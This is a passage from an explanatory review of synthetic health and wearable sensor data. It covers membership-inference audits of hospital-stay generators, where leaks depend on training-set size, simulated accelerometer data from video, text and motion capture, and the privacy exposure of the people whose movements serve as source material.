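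Five of the attacks used only the synthetic data, and most of them looked for synthetic stays unusually close to the target's. The other four also used real records of patients outside the training data. These records help because a patient with ordinary vital signs has many close synthetic neighbours whether or not she was in the training data. The table shows the AUROC of an attack that counts the synthetic stays near the target.

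| Stays in training | Diffusion-TS | KoVAE | GHOSTS | HALO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 250 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 21,057 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 100 stays or fewer, the attack identified every stay that Diffusion-TS had trained on. With 500 or more, it did no better than guessing against any generator. The other attacks gave similar or weaker results, and their best score at 250 stays was about 0.60.

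Diffusion-TS leaked patient information because it memorised training data. When trained on little data, it generated synthetic hospital stays that were much closer to the training stays than to those of other patients in the same database, and the size of this gap was a good predictor of whether attacks would succeed.

The figure of 500 applies to these generators with their default settings. Training a larger network for longer could make it memorise more than 500 stays. The audit also doesn't report how useful the synthetic stays were, and all of these attacks would fail against a generator that produced random noise.

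The attacker's real records didn't have to come from the same hospital. When the team replaced them with 8,348 stays from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals, the attacks did about as well. This suggests that a roughly similar reference set can be enough, so attackers may not need the closely matching one that Steier and colleagues doubted they would have.

### Which attacks could have found a leak

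The team checked its attacks by giving them the real training data in place of the synthetic data, which imitates the worst possible generator, one that copies all its training data. A second check gave them only 80 percent of the training data, so a perfect attack would have an AUROC of 0.90. The table shows the AUROC of eight of the attacks when given all 21,057 stays.

| What the attack measures | Given all the training data | Given 80 percent |
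| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the closest records | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Distance after time warping | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Number of records nearby | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Density of records nearby | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Density, compared with other real patients | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Distance, compared with other real patients | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Density estimated by a neural network | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| A network's guess at real or synthetic | 0.50 | 0.50 |

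The last three attacks found almost nothing even when the researchers gave them the answer. Their failure against a generator trained on 21,057 stays is therefore no evidence that the generator is safe. The two density attacks were weak when a fifth of the data was missing, and no useful generator copies as much as 80 percent of its training data.

The ninth attack converts the distance d into e^(−d). It passed both checks, but against synthetic data it gave nearly everyone the same score, even for Diffusion-TS at 100 stays, where the plain distance attacks were almost perfect. When d is large, a computer may round e^(−d) to zero for every patient, which would explain the result.

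That leaves three attacks that could have detected a leak from the largest training sets. All three check for synthetic stays that are close to a real one. Unlike the attack by Stadler and colleagues, none tests for one person's influence on the whole dataset. The Berlin team acknowledges that attacks can only give a lower bound on the risk, and expects its safety margin to shrink as attacks improve. The paper's full title calls such models "privacy preserving", but the results support a narrower claim, that these generators didn't produce near-copies when they had at least 500 stays to learn from.

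### Patients hidden by an average

AUROC is an average over everyone in the test, so it can hide serious leaks that affect a few people. Suppose a generator trained on 21,057 stays exposed 200 of them completely and none of the others. The AUROC would be

0.5 + 0.5 × 200 / 21,057 ≈ 0.505,

which rounds to 0.50 and looks like a perfect result. The audit gives detection rates only at a cutoff that flags half of all the stays. A cutoff that flagged one outsider in 100 would be a better test of whether an attacker could be sure about a few patients.

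In *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) make the same criticism of tests on generators of electronic health records (EHRs). They argue that similarity scores and overall averages can hide memorisation of individual patients, and that researchers should test these generators record by record, as they do large language models (LLMs). They compared published tests of four generators that predict a record piece by piece, and found that researchers represented patients and ran attacks inconsistently.

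In their own experiment, Stibbe and colleagues planted "canaries", distinctive markers that a model would be unlikely to produce by chance. The model reproduced the canaries of the patients it had trained on. When the researchers gave it more of a real patient's history, it filled in the rest with nearly perfect accuracy.

They designed this as a positive control, a test in which a leak should appear if the method works. The result shows that the method can find memorised patients, but not that a generator with ordinary training would memorise them.

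### From two days in hospital to years of wear

A 48-hour stay in the Berlin data contains 2,592 values, many of them repeats, because the team filled each ten-minute slot with the most recent measurement. A watch that stores heart rate once a minute produces 525,600 heart rate values a year, so a generator has far more to memorise about one person.

The limit of 500 also counts stays, which came from almost as many patients (about 1.3 stays each). Wearable datasets often contain many recordings from few people. The Leipzig stress data, for example, is based on hundreds of one-minute windows from 14 volunteers. A developer who counted windows could think such a dataset was large enough, but in number of people it resembles the smallest training sets in the audit, where every generator leaked.

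The audit tested measurements and personal details separately, but an attacker who knows a patient's heart rate will often know their age and sex too. The team acknowledges that the safe number of hospital stays may be different when a generator produces measurements and personal details together.

*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* tested attacks on encoders, which don't produce recordings. A generator trained on the same ECGs could leak more or less, so the results don't settle how much a generator of wearable data would leak.

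### Whether the guarantee is worth its price

The Berlin team argues against adding differential privacy too early. Differentially private training is sensitive to its settings and can become unstable, which makes the synthetic data less useful. Developers often respond by choosing a large ε, which keeps the data useful but guarantees very little privacy. The team recommends training on enough patients and testing the result with privacy attacks instead, because adding noise may greatly reduce accuracy to prevent a leak that attacks can't find.

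The researchers cite synthetic financial documents as an example of a weak guarantee. Their makers claimed ε = 8, but the documents contained real names, phone numbers and email addresses from public company filings. This may be because the guarantee covered only one document at a time, which would do little to hide a name that appeared in hundreds of them.

The Berlin team didn't train a private version of any of its generators, so it didn't measure the loss of data quality it warns about. GlucoSynth gives one measurement of that loss. With privacy protection, the share of accurate forecasts fell by about ten percentage points and the traces lost most of their variety. That could be too much for a company designing an insulin pump, but it might not matter for a teaching dataset.

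The argument for leaving out the noise is strongest when a dataset covers thousands of people with one short recording each, but noise also does the least damage in that case because each person's influence is already small. With a few dozen people and months of data from each, neither approach works well. Without noise, the generator is likely to memorise their data, and enough noise to prevent that would destroy most of the detail. The holder of such a dataset can still limit who receives the synthetic version. The Berlin team plans to deposit its synthetic stays under the same usage agreement as the real MIMIC-IV records.

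## Movement data generated from video, text and simulation

Most of the generators described so far learned from real recordings, so they could leak information about the people recorded. Movement data can be generated without learning from such recordings, because software can calculate what a watch would have measured from how the wrist moved. The movement can come from a video, from motion capture (a studio system that tracks markers on a performer's body) or from an animation that an AI model makes from a written description.

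### From a moving wrist to a sensor reading

Suppose a video shows Joan Pickett raising her arm to wave, and software has estimated the height of her wrist 20 times a second.

| Time (seconds) | Height of wrist (metres) | Speed since the last reading (metres per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00 | 1.000 | – |
| 0.05 | 1.002 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 1.010 | 0.16 |

Her wrist sped up by 0.12 metres per second in 0.05 seconds, an acceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared. An accelerometer also measures the force that holds it up against gravity, which adds 9.8, so a watch would read 12.2.

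The software does the same for sideways and forward movement, then uses the angle of her forearm to divide the result among the three directions the watch measures. The 12.2 appears in the direction through the watch face if her forearm is level and the face points up, or in the direction along her forearm if her arm hangs down. The software then adds random noise to imitate a real chip.

Small errors in position cause large errors in the calculated acceleration. If the software placed the wrist one millimetre too high at the middle reading, the result would be 1.6 instead of 2.4. Software therefore has to smooth the estimated positions, which can also remove small, quick hand movements.

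### Early results from video and text

*IMUTube* (Kwon, Tong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that generates IMU data from ordinary videos. An IMU, or inertial measurement unit, combines an accelerometer with a rotation sensor. The system finds each person's joints in every frame, follows each person through the video and estimates depth to get positions in three dimensions. It also works out how the camera moved, because a cyclist whom the camera follows would otherwise seem to stay still.

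The last step adjusts the simulated readings to match a small sample of real ones. The software ranks both sets and replaces each simulated value with the real value of the same rank, so the largest simulated reading becomes the largest real one. A few seconds to a few minutes of real data are enough.

Three years later, *Generating Virtual On-body Accelerometer Data from Virtual Textual Descriptions* (Leng, Kwon and Plötz, 2023) replaced the video with text. The system, IMUGPT, uses ChatGPT to write short descriptions of an activity, such as a sprinter racing for the finish line. A second model, trained on motion capture with written captions, turns each description into a moving skeleton. The rest of the process is similar.

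Both teams trained activity classifiers and tested them on real sensor readings from people not in the training data. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which are comparable only within a row because the setups differed.

| System | Test dataset | Real data only | Simulated data only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMUTube | RealWorld, 8 activities | 57.8 | 56.8 | 64.4 |
| IMUTube | Opportunity, 4 activities | 82.7 | 77.6 | 88.2 |
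| IMUTube | PAMAP2, 11 activities | 72.3 | 57.9 | 71.1 |
| IMUGPT | RealWorld, 8 activities | 71.5 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| IMUGPT | PAMAP2, 12 activities | 65.9 | 62.8 | 69.9 |
| IMUGPT | USC-HAD, 12 activities | 47.8 | 44.8 | 48.6 |

The videos in the first row showed the same volunteers and activities that the real sensors recorded. IMUTube did worst on PAMAP2, for which Kwon and colleagues used 7,255 clips from public video collections. The 11 activities in PAMAP2 include ironing and vacuum cleaning.

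On the RealWorld dataset, IMUGPT's 41 minutes of simulated movement data outperformed 1,107 minutes of real recordings. However, its motion model sometimes produced a person climbing stairs when the text described someone going down, and it can only produce activities that appear in its motion capture data.

### Training on simulated signals alone

In *UniMTS*, Zhang, Teng and colleagues (2024) pre-trained a model entirely on simulated signals. They calculated sensor readings for every joint from a public motion capture collection, then trained the model to match each recording with its written caption. During training they hid all but one to five joints, because a real user might wear only a watch. They also rotated the signals at random, because people wear devices at different angles.

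UniMTS labeled activities in 18 real datasets without any examples from them. It picked the label that best fitted each recording and was right 43.5 percent of the time on average. Guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time, and no rival model scored above 13 percent.

After further training on real examples from each dataset, UniMTS reached 90.6 percent and a model pre-trained on real wrist recordings from UK Biobank reached 85.8 percent. This is the most direct comparison of simulated and real pre-training data, but it favours UniMTS because many of the test devices were on the leg, waist or chest, where the UK Biobank model had no pre-training data. A network with the same design as UniMTS but no pre-training reached 84.7 percent, so the simulated data added about six points.

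A newer model, *AnyMo* (2026), places its virtual sensors on the surface of the body instead of inside the joints. Without any examples, it was right 35.7 percent of the time on 14 datasets, compared with 31.9 percent for UniMTS. When its developers removed the surface simulation, accuracy fell to 18.5 percent. Both models did badly on recordings of unscripted daily life. On Ego4D, which has 31 activities, UniMTS was right 3.7 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, and *AnyMo* 8.6 percent.

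More simulated data may not fix this. Darwish, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Capture is Not the Target Domain*, retrained the UniMTS design on different amounts and kinds of movement. Once given ten real examples of each activity, models that had trained only on text-generated movement scored 76.5 to 77.4, about the same as the 76.7 for models that had trained on motion capture. Without real examples, they scored 25 to 27, against 31 for motion capture.

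With the extra training, using eight times as much generated movement helped a little, but without that training it didn't close the gap. More motion capture barely helped either, and 40 percent of the collection gave almost the same result as all of it. Google's SensorFM, by contrast, was still improving with data from five million real users. Darwish and colleagues conclude that motion capture differs too much from what wearables record.

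### Where simulated data help, and where they hurt

Most developers have some real recordings and want to know whether adding simulated ones is worthwhile. *Scaling Human Activity Recognition* (Leng, Iyer and Plötz, 2025) compared video and text as sources of these simulated recordings. The table shows F1 scores for PAMAP2, in which nine people wore three sensors, and HAD-AW, in which 16 people wore an Apple Watch. The scores for each dataset come from a different type of neural network.

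| Real data used | Real only | Real and video | Real and text | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAMAP2, all | 71.4 | 82.6 | 84.3 | 90.3 |
| PAMAP2, one tenth | 37.3 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 90.3 |
| Apple Watch, all | 89.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 81.3 |
| Apple Watch, one tenth | 51.5 | 52.9 | 45.8 | 45.4 |

The simulated data made nine tenths of the real data unnecessary on PAMAP2, but they made the best network about seven to eight points worse on the Apple Watch data.

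One likely reason is the choice of activities. The team tested five PAMAP2 activities, including walking, jogging and cycling, which involve large movements. The Apple Watch activities included drawing, writing and playing the violin, which depend on small hand movements that a video or an animated skeleton captures poorly. *Fine-grained Human Activity Recognition Using Virtual On-body Acceleration Data* (2022) notes that IMUTube's developers designed it mainly for coarse movement such as walking and gym exercise. The test also favoured the real Apple Watch data, because recordings from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

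Newer systems give more control over the movement. *VSMP-IMU* (Ray, Fortes Rey and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to describe a video as a list of movements with their order, speed and size. It then varies the speed or size and generates a new animation from each version. Adding the results to real data gave an average F1 score of 78.3 on five datasets, 4 percent above the best earlier method.

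However, the control weakened when they adjusted the signals to resemble real ones. The requested speed had a correlation of 0.92 with the speed of the animation, but only 0.61 with the speed in the finished sensor data.

Nearly all these systems assume that the sensor is fixed firmly to the body. *IMUdrape* (Leng and Plötz, 2026) simulates sensors sewn into loose clothing, where the fabric slides and swings. In one example, the sensor's angle to the body went from 11 to 42 degrees in 1.6 seconds. When only one real person's data were available, adding signals from the simulated clothing and body improved F1 scores by 7 to 46 percent. A loose watch strap presents a similar problem, but a simulation would have to model the strap and the different ways wearers fasten it.

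### Compared with 18 million hours of real movement

For Inertia-1, released in July 2026, Xu and colleagues gathered 18.2 million hours of real accelerometer recordings from more than 115,000 people, mostly in UK Biobank and NHANES, and compared ten ways of training on them.

Six of the activity datasets used for Inertia-1 are also among the 18 that Zhang and colleagues used for UniMTS, but the scores aren't comparable. On PAMAP2, the best Inertia-1 model had an AUROC of 0.974 with only a simple classifier on top of its embeddings, whereas the UniMTS score of 98.0 percent is an accuracy, measured after further training of the whole encoder.

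Inertia-1 is more informative about tasks other than activity recognition. Xu and colleagues compared pre-trained models with models trained from scratch on each task. The best pre-trained model beat the models trained from scratch by 4.0 AUROC points (out of 100) on recognizing activities, 16.4 on detecting freezing of gait, and 19.7 on predicting diseases. Freezing of gait is a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which a person suddenly can't step forward. The best AUROC was 81 for depression and 79 for diabetes.

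Pre-training on real data helped most on health tasks. Simulated movement can't currently replace real data for these tasks because its source material includes no diagnoses. A clip of someone jogging comes with the label "jogging", whereas an NHANES participant's week of movement comes with answers about diabetes and depression. A developer could ask a text-to-motion model to animate "a person with diabetes walking", but the result would reflect whatever the model had learned about that phrase, which may have nothing to do with how people with diabetes walk.

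### Old age and illness

Motion capture datasets also include few of the people health researchers most want to study. Yu, Wang and Zheng (2025), in *Understanding the Representation of Older Adults in Motion Capture Locomotion Datasets*, surveyed 41 public datasets and found older adults in only eight. Those eight datasets had 121 older participants, only 75 of whom had whole-body recordings, all of walking or standing still.

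Four other datasets include younger performers pretending to be old, with about 12 minutes of forward walking in total. Yu and colleagues compared these acted walks with measures that change with age and found that many were too controlled and did not reflect real ageing. A model that learned "elderly" movement from such clips could misjudge a real 80-year-old, and would have learned almost nothing about how Parkinson's disease or arthritis affects movement.

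Simulation is more useful for events that are dangerous to record. Researchers have simulated falls to train fall detectors, according to the 2024 survey *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition Using Wearables*. These detectors still need to be tested on real falls.

### Simulated heartbeats

Software can also calculate heart signals without recording a patient. A common type of ECG simulator moves a point around a circle once per heartbeat, and the trace rises or dips at a set angle for each wave. The user sets the size and timing of the waves and how much the heart rate varies. Pulse simulators calculate how a pressure wave travels through a network of elastic tubes that represent the arteries. Both kinds of simulator are useful for training software to find heartbeats, because the exact time of every beat is known. They are less useful for training it to diagnose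 disease, because a model can learn only the signs that someone wrote into the simulator. If the simulator widens the QRS complex by the same amount in every case of a disease, a detector trained on it may miss real patients whose hearts behave differently or whose electrodes slip. Good results on simulated patients are therefore weak evidence that a model will work on real ones, and it still needs testing on real recordings.

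### Whom the source material exposes

Zhang and colleagues present training only on synthetic data as a strict privacy control. It does protect wearable users. UniMTS, for example, can't leak anyone's watch data from its pre-training, which used none. The protection doesn't extend to real recordings that a developer adds, and most of the best results above required them. Even IMUTube's adjustment step copies the largest and smallest readings from its real sample into the simulated data.

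The source material also records real people. UniMTS calculates each simulated recording from one performer's movements, so the recording keeps much of that performer's way of moving. The Beat Saber study recognised more than 50,000 players from closely related data, their head and hand movements. Performers in general-purpose motion capture are typically campus volunteers or professional actors, and six of the datasets that Yu and colleagues surveyed have only one performer. Anyone who knows which dataset a simulated file came from may therefore know whose movements it contains.

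People in online videos may not know that anyone has used their movements. IMUTube tries to leave out bystanders by keeping only the people who move more than the median person in the scene, but a passer-by who moves a lot would stay in. The harm is probably small while the video is public, because the video reveals far more than a few seconds of simulated acceleration. If the person later deletes the video, the simulated file remains, though it contains no image of their face and usually no name.

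Text descriptions don't depict anyone in particular, but the model that turns them into movement was trained on motion capture and could reproduce a performer's movements, as other generative models can copy their training data.

The same technology could make linkage attacks easier. An attacker who has a video of Joan Pickett walking, but none of her watch data, could use the video to simulate wrist readings and look for the closest match in a de-identified dataset. The match would probably be poor, since even real wrist recordings from different days rarely identified anyone in the NHANES walking study. But an ex-partner with hours of home video and a short list of candidates would have a better chance.
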